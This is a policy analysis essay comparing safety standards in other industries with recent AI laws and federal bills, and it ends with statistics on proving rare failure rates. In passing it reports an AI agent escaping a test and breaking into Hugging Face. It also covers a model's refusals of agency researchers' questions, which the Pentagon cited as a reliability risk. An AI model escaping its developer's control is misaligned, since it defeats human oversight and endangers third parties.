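The Federal Power Act contains the closest match to Commerce's phrase. Congress added a definition of "reliable operation" in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. It requires operators to keep the parts of the grid within their thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance or the unexpected failure of a part does not cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures". Uncontrolled separation means that the grid breaks into disconnected pieces. The definition expressly counts cybersecurity incidents as disturbances.

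This standard is about whether a failure on the grid spreads, so a fallen tree that leaves one street in the dark does not breach it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes detailed standards, and a federal commission approves them and can enforce them with fines. Grid planners have to simulate the loss of a line, a generator or a transformer and show that the rest of the system stays within its limits.

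Legislators could write a definition for AI in the same way, by naming the disasters to prevent, the limits to observe and the disturbances to withstand. It might require that the failure of one safeguard not give an attacker access to a dangerous capability, much as the grid must survive the loss of one line. This would be harder to apply to AI because physics sets the grid's limits. An engineer can calculate how hot a power line will get when a neighbouring line fails, but nobody can calculate what a model will do after an attacker gets past a filter. An attacker who has beaten one safeguard may also beat the next with the same trick, so treating safeguards as independent would overstate the protection.

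### British workplaces

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their employees, and members of the public affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed underground.

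Suppose a precaution would prevent half a death on average and society values preventing one death at £2 million, so the benefit is £1 million. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the employer would have to spend up to £3 million. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has also published rough limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

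ALARP can work without a precise estimate of the risk when a precaution is cheap. If one AI developer screens requests for help with pathogens at little cost, a competitor would struggle to explain why it doesn't do the same. Placing the burden of proof on the employer also helps, because employers usually know more than the regulator. But whether ALARP requires an expensive precaution, such as delaying a release by a year, depends on the size of the risk. If one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a billion, the delay could be compulsory under the first estimate and clearly excessive under the second.

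### Cars

US vehicle safety law, which dates from 1966, aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. The government sets objective performance standards, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. Cars do not need government approval before sale, but manufacturers must recall any that turn out to have a safety defect.

In 1975, an appeals court decided a case about General Motors truck wheels that tended to collapse when owners overloaded their trucks, often with heavy camper bodies. General Motors blamed the owners. The court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, and could count failures caused by abuse that the manufacturer should reasonably have foreseen. AI developers can foresee that people will try to talk models out of their refusals, so by this reasoning they could not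 dismiss the resulting harm as the user's fault.

Car recalls work because cars fail one at a time and owners can bring them back. But a developer can't take back a model once its weights are public, and a single failure of such a model could cause a catastrophe.

### Autonomous weapons

Commerce was thinking of military products when it wrote about safe and reliable operation, so the Pentagon's rules are an obvious source for a test. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack targets a person has chosen.

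Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. After later changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

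The directive defines failure unusually broadly, to include human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks. A weapon that an enemy tricks into firing at the wrong target has failed, just as one with a coding error has. The same assessment therefore covers both accidents and attacks, as Commerce's phrase also seemed to require.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical limit on failures. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 revision replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023). The new wording is also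 more realistic, since no amount of testing could ensure good behaviour against an enemy who adapts.

The Department of Defense later issued more detailed guidance. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers quantified risks and certification for particular tasks. Task-by-task certification could suit general-purpose models, because a developer might show that a model can sort satellite images well without having to show that it can do everything else.

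The directive has gaps that matter for dual-use models. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only summarizes intelligence for a human analyst. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed. The memorandum defines reliability almost exactly as NIST does, but omits the words "for a given time interval", so its definition doesn't include how long a system has to keep working.

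The Pentagon applies its AI principles unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, and a standard that relies on expert judgement needs experts to apply it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample.

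### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the department had turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

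In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which allowed it to exclude the company's products from military contracts. A California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law behind the upheld designation defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering manipulation by "any person", while the other law refers to an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic has challenged the September ruling.

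The two sides meant different things by reliability. Amodei worried that a model would make mistakes that trained soldiers would not, while the department worried that it would refuse to work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The court found this concern reasonable and did not have to decide whether the model was good enough to choose targets.

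Amodei's statement gives no error rate for the models, and the directive sets no maximum error rate. His claim is plausible, but it was about the models of early 2026, and each later generation would need new evidence. The Pentagon could fairly answer that its own testers and senior officials should decide what is reliable enough for a weapon, though that answer would be stronger if they had published a threshold.

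The Pentagon is at least considering fully autonomous use of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, under targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the article's reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

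The White House memorandum adopts the military's position on refusals. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This can make the system more reliable for the military, but a civilian regulator would probably want the opposite, since a developer's power to withdraw a dangerous model quickly is one of the best safeguards available to the public.

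### How much of this transfers to AI

These industries have three advantages that AI lacks. Their designs are fairly stable. An airliner may fly for decades, and the manufacturer has to justify each change. Engineers also know most of the ways the products fail, such as cracked metal and stuck valves. Finally, the products have defined operating limits. A flight manual states the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly, while a general-purpose model accepts any text.

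Choosing a unit of measurement is also a problem. Flight hours are a sensible unit for aircraft because each aircraft can fly only a limited number of hours. If people gave a model a billion tasks a day, a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion per task would mean one catastrophe a day on average. To limit this to one catastrophe every thousand years, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 365 trillion. An annual limit across all copies of a model would make more sense, but the permitted rate per task would then fall whenever people used the model more.

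Defenders of early AI regulation can reply that other regulators also acted before they had good data. Until 1982, when the FAA started assigning probabilities to system failures, it relied on rules such as requiring designs to survive any single fault, along with backups and safety margins "to allow for any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". The first commercial reactors in the United States started operating in the late 1950s, well before the first full study of reactor accident probabilities in 1975. Regulators required containment buildings and distance from cities because they could not say how likely an accident was.

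This is a good argument for process rules and for requiring several layers of protection, but a weaker one for safety margins. An engineer unsure how strong a beam must be can calculate the expected load and double it. An AI developer can also leave a margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but nobody knows how much ability the next round of training will add, and there is no reliable unit for measuring it.

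Early regulators also learned from disasters. Two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue around openings in the cabin. The manufacturer had tested a fuselage for fatigue, but an earlier high-pressure test had made that fuselage more resistant to fatigue than those in service. Engineers used what they learned to make later aircraft safer. Regulators can learn from failures in the same way when an AI agent deletes files or books the wrong flight, but they cannot responsibly rely on this method for a model that might help to start a pandemic.

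## What AI laws and bills require now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws are mostly management standards that require a developer to write down how it deals with the worst risks, follow its own plan and report serious incidents. None of them sets a limit like aviation's, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, and some would require government approval before release, but Congress has not passed any of them.

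### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train foundation models with more than 10^26 operations, the same number Biden used in his reporting requirement, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that states which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks.

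SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

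SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks and sets no limit on how much risk a framework may accept. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that gives expert-level help with pathogens, and another promises only that its chief executive will sign off on any such release. If both release such a model with their chief executives' approval, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million. A strict promise therefore carries more legal risk than a lax one. Publishing the frameworks encourages stricter promises, since customers and journalists can compare them, but nobody knows yet which incentive is stronger.

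New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, a requirement no other state has. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should be required to publish and implement safety frameworks.

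### The "unreasonable risk" test

Legislators in California and New York first proposed stricter rules. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required risk assessments, reasonable safeguards and outside audits, and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people would use them.

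The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's new law, and the amendments removed the ban.

An unreasonable-risk test concerns what the model might do, so a developer could fail it even with perfect paperwork. American courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. This works fairly well for a missing guard rail, but for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, it has the same weakness as Britain's workplace rule, because experts disagree widely about how likely that is. A developer could not know before release what a court would decide. A published framework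 gives the developer more certainty because the developer writes it.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

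The Act does not specify how low a systemic risk must be. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply.

The safety chapter makes the developer decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, in four steps.

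1. The developer identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It sets acceptance criteria for each risk, normally as a series of measurable tiers. The tiers describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The developer has to justify the tiers and explain why the risk is acceptable at each one.
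3. It compares the model with the criteria and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for gains in ability after the test, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that attackers might get around.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, both one by one and together. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

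Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can complete 60% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. Its testers have underestimated earlier models by up to 15 percentage points, so it applies a safety margin of 15 points and requires the safeguards once a model scores 45%. The Code does not prescribe the threshold or the margin, so another developer could choose a threshold of 80% and a margin of five points.

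The Code is still stricter than SB 53. A developer that signs it has to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable, and a framework with no stopping point would not comply. The developer also has to explain its choices to the Commission's AI Office, which can reject a weak justification. But the developer assesses its own model first, and a regulator that disagrees has to argue about tiers and margins that the developer designed. Much will depend on how often the AI Office is willing to challenge developers on these terms.

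### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities that it develops with other agencies. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or clearance.

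The benchmark therefore determines which models the government would like to examine, but no score on it keeps a model off the market. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell how capable a model has to be before officials want to examine it.

In September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes several layers of controls and audits, starting with internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevent the models from gaining unintended access to technical systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The accord is also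 voluntary, and Trump has called the approach "self-policing".

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill comes closer than any state law to specifying how safe a model must be. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but adds help with cyber weapons.

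This test is easy to state but could be very permissive, because it allows a model to be more dangerous the more useful it is. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year, and its one serious danger is a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. On a simple reading, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below 2%, a limit no aviation or nuclear regulator would accept.

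The definition also would not require cheap precautions. If a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion, it passes. The developer could leave out a $10 million safeguard that would halve the harm, even though it would save an expected $500 million. Leaving it out would probably have been unreasonable under SB 1047's test, and Britain's rule on reasonably practicable precautions would require it.

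The bill also does not specify what counts as a benefit. If customers can already buy a similar model from a competitor, the extra benefit of releasing another may be small. An assessor who counted only that extra benefit might reject a model that would pass easily if all its benefits counted.

Independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license, would apply the standard. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The verifier would assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, report at least every six months and recommend corrections. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the same period would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks,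 but nobody would have to check whether those frameworks were good enough.

A very large developer that failed the benefit test would not automatically face a penalty. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for denying a verifier access, failing to file a required response or misrepresenting the facts, but not for falling short of the acceptable level. A new under secretary for AI security would have to write rules on when developers must make corrections, which could partly make up for the missing fine. The verifier, by contrast, would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

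A failing model could also keep running while the verifier and the developer exchanged reports, unless the Secretary of Commerce stopped it. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, the definition covers a model that presents such a chance today, even if the harm might be years away. A court might well read the power more narrowly because the bill calls it an emergency power.

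The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and that the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The July bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, which was its most disputed feature. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft that led to the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

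Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19. The revision would preempt only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the full text had not been released.

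### Other federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

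The SAFE AI Act would also give powers over the pace of development to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. CAISI could require a company to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in its research. The bill is the only text discussed here that addresses the risk that one round of training could make a model too capable for the tests and safeguards its developer has prepared. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

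The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the NSA review AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to provide access to a model, and information about its training and safety tests, before releasing or substantially modifying it. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

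The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive commercial AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. The Pentagon has a similar rule for autonomous weapons. A shutdown requirement is unusually easy to check because engineers can test the mechanism without first agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe. But it offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

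Representative Ted Lieu introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Other laws and bills also differ in which incidents must be reported. California counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, while the July FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model.

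Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which *Politico* published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises it for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for making dangerous models hard to block. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

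Court review is easier to defend than Hashim allows. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reason to want the government to go through a court. But a court case takes time, and nobody can recall published weights while the judge is deciding. A temporary order with quick review, as in the FRONTIER Act, would protect the public sooner and still let the company challenge the decision.

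Some proposals are further from becoming law. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters, which is a framework and not yet a bill, would make developers of high-risk systems demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers take part in Department of Energy testing and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

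All the bills introduced so far are at an early stage. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The MONITOR Act was introduced only on December 3. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

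The table below compares the main texts. "FRONTIER Act" means the July bill.

| Law or proposal | What it judges | How much risk it allows | Who has to show what | When | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: California (in force), New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | The developer's conduct | Whatever its own framework allows | The developer publishes its framework, and the state must prove a violation | At release and afterwards | Fines, up to $1 million in California |
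| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice (in force) | The model and the developer's process | Risk the developer can justify as acceptable, with a margin | The developer justifies its decision to the AI Office | Throughout development and use | Fines, restriction or recall |
| June 2026 executive order (in effect) | The model, mainly its cyber skills | No limit | Nobody has to show anything | Up to 30 days before wider release | No consequence |
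| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | The developer's framework, governance and safeguards | Catastrophic risk smaller than the benefits | A licensed verifier assesses the developer, and the government must justify an emergency order | At least every six months | Corrections, or suspension if the risk is "imminent" |
| American AI Security Act (in committee) | The model's dangerous capabilities | Whatever the NSA's recommendations allow | The developer gives access, and the NSA evaluates | Up to 60 days before release | No release until it follows the recommendations |
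| MONITOR Act (introduced) | The model | Whatever the regulator approves | Independent verifiers assess the model | Before release | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model and the pace of development | Set by government standards | Government evaluators test the model | Before internal use or release | The government can block release |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | The model and the developer's practices | No standard that Commerce can set | Commerce must persuade a court | When Commerce goes to court | A court order |

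### Should government approve models before release?

The argument for prior approval is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. A regulator that finds a fault in a chatbot can order its developer to fix it, but an order comes too late once the developer has published a model's weights. Gottheimer argues that voluntary tests cannot replace a government review and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for the work. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory testing. Its June strategy paper, covered in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, called on CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder noted that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market, so OpenAI's motives are probably mixed.

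Reviewers may not be able to keep up with new releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's paper, points out that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each release six new models or major updates a year. At 30 days per review, the agency would have two or three reviews under way at once, or about five if it always used a 30-day extension. A well-staffed agency could manage this. But under the American AI Security Act, an overloaded agency would let models through by missing its deadlines, and under a rule with no deadline, it could hold up every release.

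Requiring approval also gives officials power over companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary June order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A licence requirement would give officials much more leverage, though they can already put pressure on developers without one. In 2026, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the controls around the start of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize how the administration already works. If they are right, a statute with published criteria and court review might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

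Supporters of transparency with audits point out that nobody knows what score a model should need to pass. A law that set a threshold now might set the wrong one, while published frameworks and outside audits let regulators learn from several developers' attempts. This approach also has the widest political support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that both large developers and safety advocates already favour disclosure and third-party audits.

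An audit against a weak framework can produce a clean report about a dangerous model. Competition could also weaken the audits. Charlie Bullock, commenting on Anthropic's draft, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act addresses that problem by licensing verifiers, and its benefit test addresses weak frameworks, though only loosely. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry pushback against the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data.

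Voluntary testing can start at once, and it gives officials access to new models without a fight in Congress or the courts. CAISI had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump opposes mandatory rules on economic grounds. When industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, he asked on social media when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

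Before the order appeared, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Safety then depends on which executives are in charge and what they choose to share. The companies that cooperate are likely to be the more careful ones, so the models that most need testing may never get it.

The case for prior approval is convincing for open-weight releases and for the few capabilities, such as help with pandemic pathogens, where one failure could be disastrous. It is much weaker for a routine update to a model that the developer hosts and can withdraw within hours. None of the pre-release schemes above is reported to make this distinction, which would also reduce the number of reviews.

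### How far these texts require safety and reliability

No American law in force requires a frontier model to be safe. The state laws require a developer to be honest about its plans and to follow them. The EU comes closer, because a developer that signs the Code may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, although the developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since the government would set the standards and test models against them. It would leave the hardest question, how much risk those standards should allow, for officials to answer later.

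These laws and bills barely cover reliability in ordinary use. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and causes an explosion that kills 60 people. Sixty deaths in one incident exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the accident would probably not count as a catastrophe under the bill or under California's law. It involves no weapon, cyberattack or escape from control, and an honest mistake would not be murder or assault if a person had made it. Deaths caused by a model that gave slightly wrong drug doses in thousands of hospitals would be even less likely to count, because each would be a separate incident.

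The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report covering a model's languages, intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks. The report would not have to include any error rates. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, supports mandatory checks for catastrophic risks. It describes unreliable business agents as an everyday risk that companies can address through voluntary verification schemes, which some states are setting up.

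The closest thing to a reliability rule is in another part of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The rule applies to finished systems with a known purpose, so it avoids the problem of judging the reliability of a general-purpose model, which has no single job. It does not define the appropriate level, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

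Two American proposals address reliability indirectly. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on how organizations should track and monitor their agents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to reduce errors without anyone setting a permitted error rate. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing liability in OpenAI's paper, called it the hardest piece to pin down. The SAFE AI Act might not help a customer whose own agent deletes the company database, because that customer is arguably not a third party.

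## What statistics can prove about rare failures

If a law set a maximum failure rate for a frontier model, the developer would need evidence that the model stays below it. The most direct evidence is a long run of test tasks without a failure, and the developer can use basic probability to calculate how long that run has to be.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on any one task, so its chance of not failing is 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, its chance of doing *n* tasks in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

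A model that fails too often can still pass a test by luck. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% chance of this, which they call 95% confidence. If *p* is the failure rate the test must rule out and *n* is the number of independent trials, then (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, a developer needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

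If the model fails once, the test can continue, but it needs more trials. The developer needs enough trials that a model with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. In *n* trials, the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which falls to 0.05 at about 4.7/*p* trials. If the model fails twice, the developer needs about 6.3/*p* trials.

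| Claim: the model fails less often than | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A regulator would have to set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance and see every run. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes a single test 5% of the time. If its developer can retake failed tests and report only the success, the model has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts.

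Good models will also often fail the no-failures test. A model with half the permitted failure rate would fail it 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail it 26% of the time. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a model with a failure rate far below the limit, or a longer test that permits some failures.

### From a test to daily use

A service that handles ten million tasks a day would fail ten times a day at a rate of one failure per million tasks. The three million clean trials that support this claimed rate equal about seven hours of the service's traffic. To show that the service fails less than once a year, the developer would need about 11 billion clean trials, or three years of traffic. In general, a clean test must cover three times the period in which a regulator would tolerate one failure.

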